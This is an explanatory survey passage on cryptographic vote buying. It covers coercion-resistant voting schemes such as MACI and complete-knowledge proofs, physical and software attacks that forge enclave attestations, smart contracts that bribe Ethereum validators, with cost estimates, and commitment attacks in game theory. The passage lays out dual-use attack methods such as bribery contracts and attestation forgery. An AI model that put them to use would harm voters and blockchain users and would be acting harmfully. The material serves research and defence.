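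Electronic elections can make bribery easier than paper ones. In many designs, voters post encrypted votes on a public board so that anyone can check the count. The encryption uses a random number, which a voter can reveal to a buyer, who can then repeat the encryption and confirm the vote. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994) pointed out in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* that all earlier verifiable schemes gave voters a receipt of this kind, whereas a voting booth gives them "plausible deniability". A system is receipt-free if voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. Other researchers later showed that Tuinstra and Benaloh's scheme was not receipt-free.

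Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005) argued in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* that receipt-freeness is too weak to prevent coercion. Suppose Maria supports a proposal and her employer opposes it. The election is receipt-free, but officials publish the names of everyone who voted. The employer can't check how Maria voted, but can order her not to vote and can use the list to check that she obeyed. The employer can also demand her private key, test it against her public key, and vote in her place.

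Another tactic is to make people submit ballots filled in at random, so that not even the voter knows which side a ballot supports. If 100 workers would have voted 80 to 20 for the proposal, their random ballots would split about evenly and wipe out the proposal's 60-vote lead.

Coercion resistance means that a briber or coercer cannot tell whether a voter obeyed any of these demands. In Juels and colleagues' scheme, each voter receives a secret credential at registration and submits an encrypted copy of it with their ballot. The officials shuffle the ballots and compare the credentials with the voter roll while both are encrypted. They discard ballots with false credentials without learning who sent them. Maria can therefore give her employer a made-up credential. The employer votes no with it, the officials discard that ballot, and Maria votes yes with her real credential.

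The scheme has several requirements:

- Voters need an anonymous way to submit ballots, since anyone who can see who voted can force people to abstain.
- They must also receive their credentials without interference, perhaps by post.
- Voters cannot write in a candidate's name, because a briber could ask for a meaningless string of letters and look for it in the results.
- The work of counting grows with the square of the number of voters, so the original version suited only small elections.

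### The case for trusted hardware

Hacking Distributed argued in 2018 that such schemes cannot protect a permissionless vote, meaning one that anybody can join without approval. The argument has four premises:

1. People who join without approval make their own private keys.
2. They can make those keys inside an enclave that obeys a briber.
3. Existing coercion-resistant schemes do not help, because they rely on a trusted party to set up the keys.
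4. Only more trusted hardware can show that voters have access to their own keys.

The post concluded that permissionless electronic voting "*requires* trusted hardware".

A group can avoid the problem by giving up permissionless entry. Vitalik Buterin has argued that a vote protected against collusion needs someone to check identities anyway, because otherwise one person could gather many identities and collude with themselves. Whoever checks identities could check the keys too. This argument is weaker for a DAO that counts votes by tokens, since splitting tokens between accounts gains no extra votes.

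Hardware prototypes support the claim that people can lock up their own keys. But an enclave can go offline, so a single one guarantees only that nobody but the briber can cast the vote. A network of enclaves gives a stronger guarantee. A group of computers can also hold a key in pieces, so key encumbrance does not depend entirely on enclaves.

Hacking Distributed's evidence about existing schemes is weaker than it looks, because the sentence it quotes from Juels and colleagues about a trusted party generating keys refers to the keys of the officials who count the votes, not the voters. The post's premise still holds for their scheme, which separately assumes that a trustworthy registrar gives voters their credentials.

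The claim that only trusted hardware can help is the least convincing. People who make their own keys do need to prove that they have access to them, but they can do this without an enclave. Researchers have since shown that a voter can use an ordinary Bitcoin-mining machine, which nobody has to trust to keep a secret. A voter can also prove access in person with two envelopes.

### Proving that a key is free

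An ordinary cryptographic proof that someone knows a key doesn't show that they can use it freely, because an enclave can produce the proof for them. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stronger standard. A person has complete knowledge of a key if they can use it for anything they like. To prove this, they must pass the key, or enough information to calculate it, through a device whose input they can read.

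In the enclave version, the voter enters the key into a small program that confirms it received it, and remote attestation shows that this program ran. A key locked inside a briber's enclave would have to leave it to pass this test, provided that nobody can run one enclave inside another.

The other main version uses a mining chip, which can try more than a million times as many solutions to a certain kind of puzzle as an ordinary processor in the same time. These chips accept only unencrypted input. The voter gets a few seconds to solve a puzzle, and every attempt must include a valid answer to a mathematical challenge:

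s = r + c × k

Here k is the private key, r is a secret random number that the voter has already fixed, c is the challenge, and s is the answer. Two answers with the same r reveal the key, although a single answer reveals nothing useful. If k is 7 and r is 5, the answer to challenge 2 is 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 and the answer to challenge 3 is 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Anyone who sees both can calculate k as (26 − 19) ÷ (3 − 2) = 7. Real keys are far larger, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number.

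The puzzle is hard enough that the voter will almost certainly have to answer several challenges and send the answers to the chip. Someone watching the chip's input can therefore work out the key. The person checking the proof sees only the answer that solved the puzzle, so they cannot work out the key.

Kelkar and colleagues tested this with an old mining machine that cost about $100. The voter had to solve more than half of 12 puzzles, with 12 seconds for each. They calculated that the machine would pass more than 99.9% of the time, while an enclave network with 10,000 ordinary processors would pass less than 0.01% of the time. Checking the proof on Ethereum cost about $118 at October 2023 prices.

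Kelkar and colleagues also built an Android app for people without special equipment. The user types in the key, and the phone's secure hardware certifies the app and the operating system. Ethereum fees were about $23 for each of the several certificates in a proof. The phone's maker could link the phone to the account, and malicious apps could trick people into typing their keys. At least one phone model reportedly passed a similar integrity check even when its software was compromised. They therefore recommend the app mainly as an extra safeguard, or where little is at stake.

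Each key needs only one proof, because once someone has seen a key, nobody can later show that this person kept no copy. But the proof shows only that somebody could read the key. If a voter rents a mining machine, that somebody may be the machine's owner rather than the voter. Kelkar and colleagues think this would still discourage bribery, since few people would sell a vote if it exposed the key to their money. A briber might also pay voters not to read their keys, if the briber could detect whether they had.

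Complete knowledge lets voters disobey a briber but does not hide that they did. If a DAO publishes its votes, a contract can still check them and pay. Complete knowledge also doesn't fully repair schemes that rely on fake credentials, because an enclave can reveal to the briber which credential is real. It works best where voters can secretly vote again.

### Changing keys in secret

Buterin (2019) proposed a system of this kind in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, usually called MACI. Voters register their public keys and put down a deposit. During a vote, they post messages on a blockchain, encrypted so that only an operator can read them. A message can cast a vote or replace the voter's key. The operator goes through the messages in order, ignores any that the voter's current key did not sign, and publishes the result with a proof that the count is correct.

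The table shows how Maria could cheat a briber who wants a yes vote.

| Time | Maria's message | Key that signs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Replace key A with key B | A | Key B takes over |
| 11:00 | Vote yes | A | Operator ignores it |
| 12:00 | Vote no | B | Operator counts it |

Maria can prove to the briber that she sent the 11:00 message and that it says yes, but she can't prove that she hadn't already changed her key, because the briber can't read the other messages or tell which are hers.

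If the briber demands the key itself, Maria and the briber can each try to replace it before the other does. Buterin put the briber's chance of doing so first at 50%. Anyone who has the key can also take Maria's deposit, which gives her a reason not to hand it over.

The operator can see who changed keys and how everyone voted, so the protection against bribery fails if the operator works with a briber. PSE's *Welcome to MACI*, from the group that maintains the software, says a dishonest operator still cannot censor or tamper with the vote. *Adding anonymization to MACI* proposes letting voters swap their keys for new ones that the operator can't trace to them. This would protect their privacy, but resistance to bribery would still depend on the operator.

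Replies to Buterin's post pointed out other ways to prove a vote. Someone who sends the first message of the poll can show that they could not have changed their key earlier. If they vote and then immediately replace their key with a useless one, they can't change the vote later either. Buterin suggested that voting software could change everyone's key at the start, so that hardly anyone could be sure of going first. Another reply warned that withdrawing a deposit with the original key might reveal that the voter had never replaced it.

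Encumbered keys are a more serious problem, and Buterin acknowledged that MACI did not solve it. If Maria creates key A inside an enclave that won't sign key changes, she cannot send the 10:00 message, so the briber knows that her yes vote will count. She can also safely sell the use of her key to a buyer whose enclave won't take the deposit.

Requiring proof of complete knowledge at registration would allow Maria to use her key outside the enclave and change it in secret. Buterin also described a way to check keys in person. Maria splits her key into two numbers that add up to it, publishes a public counterpart for each, and seals the numbers in separate envelopes. An official opens one envelope and checks the number inside, which reveals nothing about the key. Someone without full access to the key can fill in only one envelope correctly, so they have a 50% chance of getting caught. Ten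 checks with new numbers each time would reduce the chance of cheating successfully to 1 in 1,024.

### When enclaves fail

Recent attacks have weakened the hardware that both vote buyers and their opponents might use. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes TEE.fail, which puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot and defeats the latest protections from three chipmakers. *Attestable Audit* (2026) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, researchers used the method to forge an attestation that passed at Intel's highest trust level.

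Intel (2025) said its enclaves were not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no fix. Flashbots points out that an attestation looks the same whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or a garage.

More attacks followed in 2026. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small device, described in *DDRop*, that makes a processor read old data as if it were new. They used it to forge attestations on Intel's system for protecting virtual machines. Other attacks need only software:

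- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains how to extract the secret behind attestations on the first generation of chips with AMD's equivalent system.
- *Mior* (2026) lets whoever controls the host computer's software read and change the memory of AMD's protected machines or forge their attestations.
- *SKYFALL* leaks data from AMD's protected machines.

Attestation can also fail when the enclave is intact. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can redirect a connection so that a user checks a genuine machine but sends data to a compromised one. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

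These weaknesses make hidden vote buying riskier. In the 2018 Dark DAO design, sellers run the wallet on their own machines, so a seller could extract the key or forge an attestation and sell a vote they still controlled. The buyer can guard against this by paying after the count, but only if votes are public. A buyer could also cheat sellers by forging evidence that the money was locked up. Anyone who broke into the cartel's enclaves might also find a list of its members or the keys to their money.

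A proof of complete knowledge still works if someone reads the enclave's memory, since the enclave was supposed to release the key anyway. But Kelkar and colleagues warn that forged attestations would let people fake the proof. The voter has a motive to cheat and probably has the machine at home. A briber with one stolen attestation key might produce false proofs for thousands of voters, unless the DAO limited how many it accepted from each device.

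*Attestable Audit* recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider, run the enclaves. A vote buyer can follow that advice more easily, because buyers and sellers can use a network that neither of them runs, as in the prototypes on Oasis Sapphire. But if a cloud provider ran the complete-knowledge test, the provider would see the key and the voter might not. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related safeguard, in which a trusted organisation vouches for its own machines so that attestations forged elsewhere do not pass as its own.

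Oasis said two physical attacks in 2025 did not affect its network, though they forced four other blockchain projects to make emergency upgrades. Vote buyers might therefore still find a usable network. Kelkar and colleagues also note that the person who can break an enclave may not be the person whose key it holds. A vote seller on a remote network gains nothing from an attack that only the network's operators can carry out.

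Chipmakers could also deliberately undermine a hidden cartel. Allen and colleagues warn that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for fake enclaves and add them to a network. Investigators might use the same method to join a Dark DAO, although this would not necessarily let them read the enclaves already running. But the manufacturer could also help someone fake proofs of complete knowledge, which is another reason for defenders to prefer mining chips or in-person checks.

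### Registration, delay and punishment

One reply to Buterin's post argued that a rule requiring people to control their own keys could not be enforced unless they turned up in person. Checking keys in person is expensive, but Buterin designed MACI so that people could register once and use the same registration for many votes. In-person checks would be easier for a club or a city than for a DAO whose members live around the world and use pseudonyms.

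A briber could still demand collateral from voters who have free access to their keys. Suppose Maria leaves $500 with the briber and will lose it if she disobeys. This works if her vote is public, but if she can secretly change it, the briber doesn't know whether to keep the money. In-person registration therefore protects voters much better when the ballot is also secret.

Delaying the publication of votes does little to prevent bribery, since a contract can withhold payment until the votes are published. When a commenter on Buterin's post suggested replacing the operator with a system in which voters reveal information after the election, Buterin answered that such schemes fail if the briber is "a little more patient".

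A delay between the vote and its effects could be more useful, because members would have time to withdraw their money or stop a payment from the treasury. But somebody has to notice the problem and have the power to act. A proposal to empty the treasury is easy to spot, but a committee member elected with secretly bought votes may look no different from any other. The people who can block a payment also become worth bribing.

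Deposits deter vote selling only if the voter risks losing them. Giving a stranger the key to a $100 deposit for a $30 bribe would be foolish, but an enclave that lets the stranger vote without touching the deposit removes that risk. Fines for vote selling require evidence, and a hidden cartel is designed to leave none, though a reward for betraying the cartel might produce some.

Criminal law can punish the people who use a contract even if nobody can stop the contract. Suppose someone who sells their vote for $30 has a one in 1,000 chance of a conviction that would cost them $50,000. The expected loss is $50, so the bribe is no longer worth taking. The threat should work best against company founders, professional delegates and large holders whose identities are known, who are often the people whose votes a briber most wants. The threat will do less to deter small holders who use pseudonyms,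 especially in countries that do not prosecute vote selling.

The U.S. law on paying for votes applies to buyers and sellers but not to someone who only publishes a smart contract, so the programmer is harder to prosecute. Prosecutors would probably have to show that the programmer had helped with a particular crime. A broader ban on writing such code could also apply to researchers, such as Austgen and colleagues, who publish it as a warning.

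Arresting or even convicting the buyer before voting closes may not stop the bribes, because the money stays in the contract and voters can still collect it by voting as the buyer asked. A court order to withdraw the offer would have no effect unless the contract lets the buyer cancel it.

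## Bribing the validators who run the blockchain

The validators who run a blockchain can stop a smart contract from paying, even though a court can't. They choose which transactions to record, and a contract does nothing until one of them records a transaction that triggers it. A contract is therefore only as reliable as the validators, and other contracts can pay them to misbehave.

*Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack* (Awathare, 2025) analyses a simple case. Suppose Bob locks up $10,000 for Alice. She can claim it by revealing a secret before a deadline, after which Bob can take it back. Alice sends her claim 20 blocks before the deadline and offers a $5 fee to whoever records it. Bob uses a second contract to promise $6 for each block that omits her claim, plus $6 to whoever triggers the payments at the end. If everyone accepts, Bob pays $126 plus fees and gets the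 $10,000 back, even though Alice did everything the original contract required.

Bob has to win over everyone who produces a block before the deadline. If a tenth of block producers always refuse and the deadline is 20 blocks away, the chance that none of them produces a block in that time is about 12%. With 100 blocks to go, it is about 0.003%, so a long deadline is a good defence. Some repaired versions of the contract make Bob put down an extra deposit that block producers can seize if he cheats. Awathare found that one block producer can then bribe the others to hide Alice's claim and seize the deposit even when Bob is honest.

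Harmful contracts have the same weakness. Once the seller of a leaked film has sent the master key to the network, donors could pay block producers to leave it out of the blockchain until the deadline passes. The donors would then have both the film and their money.

### From rented mining power to bribery contracts

In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to solve puzzles, and the winner adds the next block and collects a reward. If the chain splits into rival branches (a fork), miners normally follow the branch that took the most computation to produce. Someone who controls most of the mining power can therefore replace recent blocks, for example to take back a payment after receiving the goods.

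Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, credit Joseph Bonneau with the first peer-reviewed description of bribing miners to do this, published in 2016. One of Bonneau's ideas was that an attacker could run a mining pool, a group of miners who share rewards, and attract members by paying slightly more than they could earn elsewhere. The members would have to trust the attacker to pay.

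Smart contracts removed the need for that trust. Velner, Teutsch and Luu (2017), in *Smart Contracts Make Bitcoin Mining Pools Vulnerable*, described contracts that pay a pool's members to withhold their solutions from its operator. A year later, McCorry, Hicks and Meiklejohn (2018), in *Smart contracts for bribing miners*, presented three more:

- CensorshipCon let a briber control which transactions Ethereum recorded. Ethereum then paid a consolation reward for some blocks that had lost the race to join the chain, and this reward covered part of the bribe. The briber needed at least 25% of the mining power.
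- HistoryRevisionCon paid miners to build a new branch with a different history. The contract checked that the new branch met the briber's conditions before paying.
- GoldfingerCon paid miners in one currency for damaging another, for example by producing empty Bitcoin blocks. Checking that a Bitcoin block was empty cost about $0.50.

Some people would find some of these bribes acceptable. A post on Bentham's Gaze about the three contracts notes that a bug in a popular wallet had locked up more than 519,000 ether. The owners could have offered miners a share for rewriting the blockchain's history to free the ether, and much of the community might have accepted that. The post left open whether similar contracts would work on a blockchain without miners.

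### Buying votes for a rival block

In 2022, Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, who each stake at least 32 ether to propose and vote on new blocks. In each 12-second slot, one validator may propose a block, and about one in 32 validators vote for the block they consider the latest. If the chain forks, the branch with more votes wins. A block that arrives on time also gets a temporary bonus worth 40% of one slot's votes.

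Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, built and tested three contracts for bribing these validators. The first, PayToAttest, buys votes. Suppose an honest validator has just proposed a block full of profitable trades, and the briber is due to propose the next two blocks:

1. In the honest validator's slot, the briber pays other validators to vote for the previous block instead of the new one.
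2. In the next slot, the briber proposes a rival block and pays validators to vote for it.
3. In the third slot, the briber adds another block to the rival branch and receives the 40% bonus.

The rival branch wins if

2(1 − α)(1 − β) ≤ 0.4 + α + (1 − α)β.

Here α is the briber's share of all staked ether, and β is the fraction of the remaining stake whose owners will take any profitable bribe. The left side is two slots of honest votes for the original block, and the right side is the sum of the bonus, the briber's own votes and the bought votes. If α is 0.1, the condition becomes 1.8(1 − β) ≤ 0.5 + 0.9β, so β must be at least about 0.48.

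Those bribed validators hold about 43% of all the stake, which makes 53% together with the briber's 10%. The attack needs this combined total however the two sides split it. If the briber instead prepares in advance, by secretly building a block before the honest one appears and publishing it afterwards, a similar formula gives a combined total of just over 20%.

A briber with 10% of the stake can expect to control the two slots right after an honest block about 65 times a day. Validators' duties are public at least 6.4 minutes ahead, so the briber has time to prepare.

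Soóki-Tóth and colleagues estimated that the bribes would total less than 0.09 ether, or about $334, for every combination of α and β for which the attack works. They used network data from April 2025 and assumed that validators accept any bribe larger than the voting reward they give up. A proposer can typically earn more than this from one block by choosing and ordering its transactions, so the attack could pay for itself.

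The price is low because validators earn so little from a single vote. About 35,000 validators vote in each slot, and if 43% of them shared $334, each would get about two cents. Claiming a bribe cost about $1.52 in fees in July 2025, so validators would have to claim in groups. The published contract allows this, but it fixes the group in advance and pays only if every member signs. Dividing the validators into 100 smaller groups would cost about $370 in fees, more than the $334 in bribes.

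The estimate also assumes that validators don't worry about the attack reducing the value of ether. Someone with 10,000 validators would earn about $7 in bribes per slot while holding some $1.2 billion of ether. If they had one chance in 1,000 of deciding the result, and a successful attack lowered the price by just 0.1%, their expected loss would be about $1,200. The $334 figure is best read as the price of bribing validators who ignore this risk.

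### Paying validators to leave

The second contract, PayToExit, pays validators who prove that they have left. Each departure increases the briber's share of the remaining stake. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues considered Lido, the largest staking organisation, which had about 23.9% of the stake. To reach a third, enough to threaten the network's ability to keep confirming transactions, Lido would need 317,982 other validators to leave. The researchers estimated that it would have to pay each one 9.23 ether, or about $41,000 in September 2025.

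They described this as affordable for a motivated attacker, but the total is about 2.9 million ether, or $13 billion. The extra staking rewards would not cover it. The briber would need another source of profit worth more than 250,000 ether a year, or a strong wish to damage Ethereum.

The price of 9.23 ether is the present value of the nine years of rewards a validator gives up by leaving. Rewards rise as others leave, so the last of the 317,982 validators to decide would be earning about 1.48 ether a year. Discounted at 8% a year, nine years of these rewards are worth about 6.25 times one year's, which gives the 9.23 ether.

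Several simplifications affect this figure:

- Nine years account for only half the present value of rewards that continue forever, so a validator who planned to stay indefinitely would want about 18.5 ether.
- Validators who leave get their deposits back. If they can earn interest on that ether elsewhere, they will accept less.
- Everyone receives the price that the last validator requires. A contract that started lower and raised its offer as people left would be cheaper.
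- The model treats all validators as identical and ignores the queue to leave.

A validator can also exploit the contract by leaving, taking the bribe, and rejoining from a new address with the same money. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest replacing the single payment with regular ones that stop if the validator moves the money, but they did not build that version. The contract they built could cost the briber billions without reducing the number of validators for long.

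### Auctioning the random draw

Ethereum chooses future proposers with a shared random number called RANDAO. Each proposer contributes a number that they cannot choose, because it comes from their digital signature. They can either publish their block, which adds the number, or withhold it. The last proposer in each round of 32 slots can therefore choose between two results, and someone who controls the last three slots can choose among eight (2³).

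The third contract, PayToBias, lets that proposer auction the choice. The proposer reveals their number early, so other validators can calculate which result would give them more turns and bid for it. Suppose they bid 0.1 ether for publishing and 0.3 for withholding, and publishing the block also earns the proposer 0.05. The proposer would earn 0.15 by publishing and 0.3 by withholding, so they withhold. The contract can confirm that the block is missing by checking the gap between the timestamps of the neighbouring blocks. Validators who didn't bid may get fewer turns than their stake should give them.

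### Bribes for obedience, bribes for success

Karakostas and colleagues studied a more destructive attack, in which bribed validators sign two conflicting blocks so that different people see different transaction histories. They compared "guided" bribes, which pay validators for following the briber's instructions whether or not the attack succeeds, with "effective" bribes, which pay only if it succeeds.

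Suppose there are 100 equal validators, an attack needs 34 of them, and its success would cost each validator $10,000 through a fall in the currency's price. The briber offers each validator a guided bribe of $100. If everyone else is honest, one validator can take the money without causing harm, so universal honesty is not an equilibrium. Universal bribery is an equilibrium, because a validator who refused would lose the $100 and the attack would still succeed. There are also equilibria in which exactly 33 validators accept. The attack fails, and nobody else wants to join, because a 34th would gain $100 and lose $10,000.

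An effective bribe of $100 pays only if the attack succeeds. If everyone else is honest, the attack fails and a validator who obeys the briber earns nothing. It is now an equilibrium for all validators to stay honest, but also for all of them to obey the briber. The P + epsilon attack instead pays only if it fails.

A blockchain can discourage guided bribes by slashing, which means confiscating the deposits of validators who break certain rules. Karakostas and colleagues proved that slashing makes universal honesty an equilibrium if each validator's deposit is worth at least as much as their bribe. But universal bribery can still be an equilibrium too, because a successful attack reduces the value of the deposits.

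Suppose each validator has a deposit worth $96,000, which would fall to $19,200 after a successful attack, and the bribe is $20,000. A validator who expects the attack to fail will refuse, because accepting would mean losing $96,000. One who expects it to succeed will accept, because refusing would save only $19,200. The more the attack reduces the currency's value, the less the penalty deters validators who expect it to succeed. If the attack would make the currency worthless, even a tiny bribe could sustain an equilibrium in which validators expect the attack to succeed and therefore accept.

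Karakostas and colleagues also showed that if the briber's budget is at most a third of total deposits, there is an equilibrium in which the attack fails, however the briber divides the money. In January 2024, that limit was $21.5 billion for Ethereum and about $30 million for Polkadot, a smaller blockchain.

Slashing requires proof of an offence. Two signatures on conflicting blocks are proof, but a missing transaction is not, because the validator may never have received it. None of the three contracts from 2025 requires a slashable offence. Validators can vote for an older block, leave, or miss a turn without being slashed, so the billions of dollars in deposits do little to prevent these bribes.

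### Why many small participants can be cheaper to corrupt

*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that miners, like a DAO's token holders, can be cheaper to bribe when power is spread among many of them. Suppose a miner would lose $1,000 in rewards by joining an attack, and $1 million in future earnings if the attack succeeded. The economist Eric Budish had earlier assumed that a briber would have to cover both losses, or $1,001,000. But if the miner's choice has only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the attack succeeds, the miner's expected loss from joining is $1,100.

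The saving grows quickly as miners get smaller. A miner with a tenth of another's mining power has about a tenth as much to lose and a tenth of the chance of deciding the result, so it would want only about a hundredth as much to take the risk.

Newman estimated the cost of rewriting about a day of Bitcoin's history, assuming that miners with 60% of the mining power were willing to take part and none had more than 5%. The expected cost was at most $310 million, but if the attack went badly, the briber might owe as much as $60 billion. A contract would need to lock up the full $60 billion in a currency other than bitcoin, since a successful attack might make bitcoins worthless.

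The operator of a mining pool may control a lot of mining power while keeping only a small part of the income, and so bear less of the damage than a single miner of the same size. Newman calculated that an operator who keeps 1% of a pool's profits could be as easy to bribe as an independent miner a hundredth of the pool's size. The same concern could apply to companies that stake other people's ether.

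For Ethereum, Newman concluded that slashing removes most of this discount, because participants in such an attack would lose their stakes whether or not it succeeded. That conclusion does not cover bribes for votes or departures that the rules allow. Even in those cases, small validators may accept small bribes that are impractical to pay, since the fee for claiming a two-cent bribe is many times larger than the bribe.

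### What has happened in practice

These papers report working code and calculations, but no case in which a contract bribed validators into an attack. Bribery could still have gone unnoticed, because payments can take place outside the blockchain.

People have openly threatened to spend money on such attacks. Bentham's Gaze quotes the founder of BTC.TOP, a mining pool, who claimed to have prepared $100 million to kill a rival version of Bitcoin. Newman points out that miners did not leave another pool, F2Pool, in large numbers when it manipulated the times on its blocks. This suggests that some miners will tolerate misconduct that slightly increases their income, though helping to destroy the currency would be far more serious.

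In 2025 the mining pool Qubic attacked the digital currency Monero by selfish mining, which means hiding newly found blocks so that other miners waste their work. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) estimates that the pool averaged 23.38% of the mining power. Its share briefly approached or passed 50%, but the pool never gained the lasting control it claimed. The attack shows that a dangerous amount of mining power can be gathered, but these figures do not show that Qubic gathered it through bribery.

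Ethereum's validators already accept payments from specialists who assemble profitable blocks for them to propose. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect that validators could similarly run software that looks for bribes and accepts any that pay enough. Such software would make even a tiny bribe worth taking if fees were low.

### How upgrades change the price

Two Ethereum upgrades made the 2025 contracts practical. Dencun, in March 2024, made it easier for contracts to check what validators had done. Pectra, in May 2025, made all validators who vote for the same block sign an identical message, so a contract can check thousands of votes almost as cheaply as one.

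Other changes could make the bribes harder or more expensive. If Ethereum finalised each block within its own slot, a briber would have no time to replace it. If proposers could not influence the random number, PayToBias would no longer work. A longer wait for withdrawn deposits would make it more expensive to bribe validators to leave, but it would also make honest staking less attractive. Higher staking rewards would make all three bribes more expensive, but would probably increase inflation.

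The 2025 estimates depend on that year's rules and prices. If an upgrade changed the 40% bonus, a briber would need a different number of votes. If it changed staking rewards, the price of each bribe would change. An upgrade that only lowered transaction fees would make small bribes cheaper to collect without changing the fork condition.

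## Threats and cartels enforced by code

Most of the contracts described so far offer people money. A contract can also enforce a threat that would otherwise be empty, such as the factory owner's threat to dismiss workers after a vote.

### Cutting off your own choices

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, analyzed how such contracts change a game. They represent the game as a tree in which each fork is one player's choice and each end point gives every player's payoff. Before play starts, a player may deploy a contract that permanently cuts off some of their own branches. Which branches it cuts can depend on the contracts that other players deploy later. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, called this kind of irrevocable, conditional commitment an absolute commitment.

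A player can do this by demanding that the others deploy one exact program. It is easy to check whether two pieces of code are identical, so the player's software doesn't need to analyze what the others' software does.

In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, Ben has a coin and can keep it or give it to Ana, who can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without contracts, Ben keeps the coin because he knows Ana has nothing to gain from a war and won't start one. The payoffs are (0, 1), with Ana's first. If Ana can deploy a contract that automatically starts the war when Ben keeps the coin, he has to choose between losing the coin and losing everything. He gives her the coin, the war never happens, and the payoffs become (1, 0).

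Suppose Ana and Ben have each put $1,000 into a joint blockchain account that pays out only if both sign. Ana could threaten not to sign unless she gets $1,900, but Ben would expect her to give in eventually, since refusing would cost her $1,000. If she first encumbers her key so that it can sign only that split, Ben has to accept $100 or get nothing.

### The advantage of committing first

Ben can protect himself by committing before Ana does. In the coin game, his contract would keep the coin whatever she commits to. An automatic war would then be certain, so Ana would not set one up, and the payoffs would return to (0, 1). Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that being able to commit first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract.

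Their model assumes that each player can see the contracts already in place. If Ana locked her key to sign only the $1,900 split at the same moment that Ben locked his to sign only an even split, neither could ever release the money.

Landis and Schwartzbach also discuss the British prime minister's letters of last resort, which tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate deters an enemy who knows about it. But an enemy might already have committed to attack if the prime minister writes such an order. Britain would then have to choose between war and having no deterrent. If Britain could commit first, it could threaten to attack any enemy that planned to retaliate, and promise not to retaliate itself if its enemies made the same promise. The enemies would agree, and all sides could withdraw their submarines.

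A threat can therefore lead to disarmament as well as theft. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) similarly finds that commitments that depend on others' actions can help investors reach efficient outcomes that would not otherwise be equilibria.

On a blockchain, the order of commitments depends on the system that adds new blocks. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) treats this order as random. But a player might bribe a validator to record their contract first, and some of the money gained from the threat would then go to the validator.

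Someone else can also defuse a threat by committing before the person making it. In another of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, Ana chooses left or right. If she goes left, Cleo picks outcome 1 or 2. If she goes right, Ben picks outcome 3 or 4. The table ranks the outcomes for each person from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | Who can pick it | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cleo | 2 | 3 | 2 |
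| 2 | Cleo | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Ben | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Ben | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without contracts, Ana goes right and Ben picks outcome 3. With a contract, Ana can threaten to go left unless Ben commits to outcome 4. If she went left, Cleo would pick outcome 2, which is the worst for Ben, so he gives in.

If Cleo can commit before Ana, Cleo can promise to pick outcome 1 whenever Ana makes this threat. Ben would rather have outcome 1 than outcome 4, so he would refuse, and Ana does better not to threaten him. Cleo cannot help if she commits last, because Ben has already obeyed or refused by then, and if he has refused, she would rather pick outcome 2. Landis and Schwartzbach proved that, in general, once a player has a successful attack, giving someone else a commitment at the end of the sequence cannot undo it.

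### Which games are safe?

A game is Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make absolute commitments, whatever order they commit in. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a dominant firm that commits to its plans before its rivals choose theirs. A Stackelberg attack uses an absolute commitment to shift a game to an outcome that favours the attacker.

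Checking whether a game is resilient is hard because there are so many possible contracts. A player with 20 separate two-way choices can leave each one open or cut off either side, which allows 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different contracts. A player who commits earlier can plan a different response to each of them. Landis and Schwartzbach showed that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. A fast method exists for two-player games in which both players can see all earlier moves. With three players and some hidden moves, the problem is NP-hard even when only one player can commit.

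Finding the best possible contract is just as impractical for attackers, but they need only one that works, while a designer has to rule out every contract that would work.

Small games can still be checked by hand. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two escrow contracts and found that only one was resilient.

The first, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, is for digital goods. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the item (a short code calculated from the file), and the buyer and seller each put down a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the file with the fingerprint. A buyer who disputes a genuine file still pays for it and loses the deposit. Suppose the price is $100, the item is worth $150 to the buyer, and each deposit is $20. The table omits the item's value to the seller.

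| | Buyer accepts | Buyer disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sends the real item | Buyer $50, seller $100 | Buyer $30, seller $100 |
| Seller sends a wrong item | Buyer −$100, seller $100 | Buyer $0, seller −$20 |

Normally the seller sends the real item and the buyer accepts it. But a seller who commits first can threaten to send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to a false dispute. The buyer prefers $30 to nothing, so they obey and lose their deposit.

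The seller gains nothing from this, since they get $100 either way. The result assumes that people who are indifferent between two outcomes will choose the one that is worse for others. In practice, a seller would have a better motive if they could demand an extra payment for sending the real item, a possibility left out of this analysis. In the simplified version shown here, a deposit above $50 would prevent the attack, because a false dispute would then cost the buyer more than going without the item. In the full version, the seller can also submit garbage, and Landis and Schwartzbach say the attack then works whatever the deposit.

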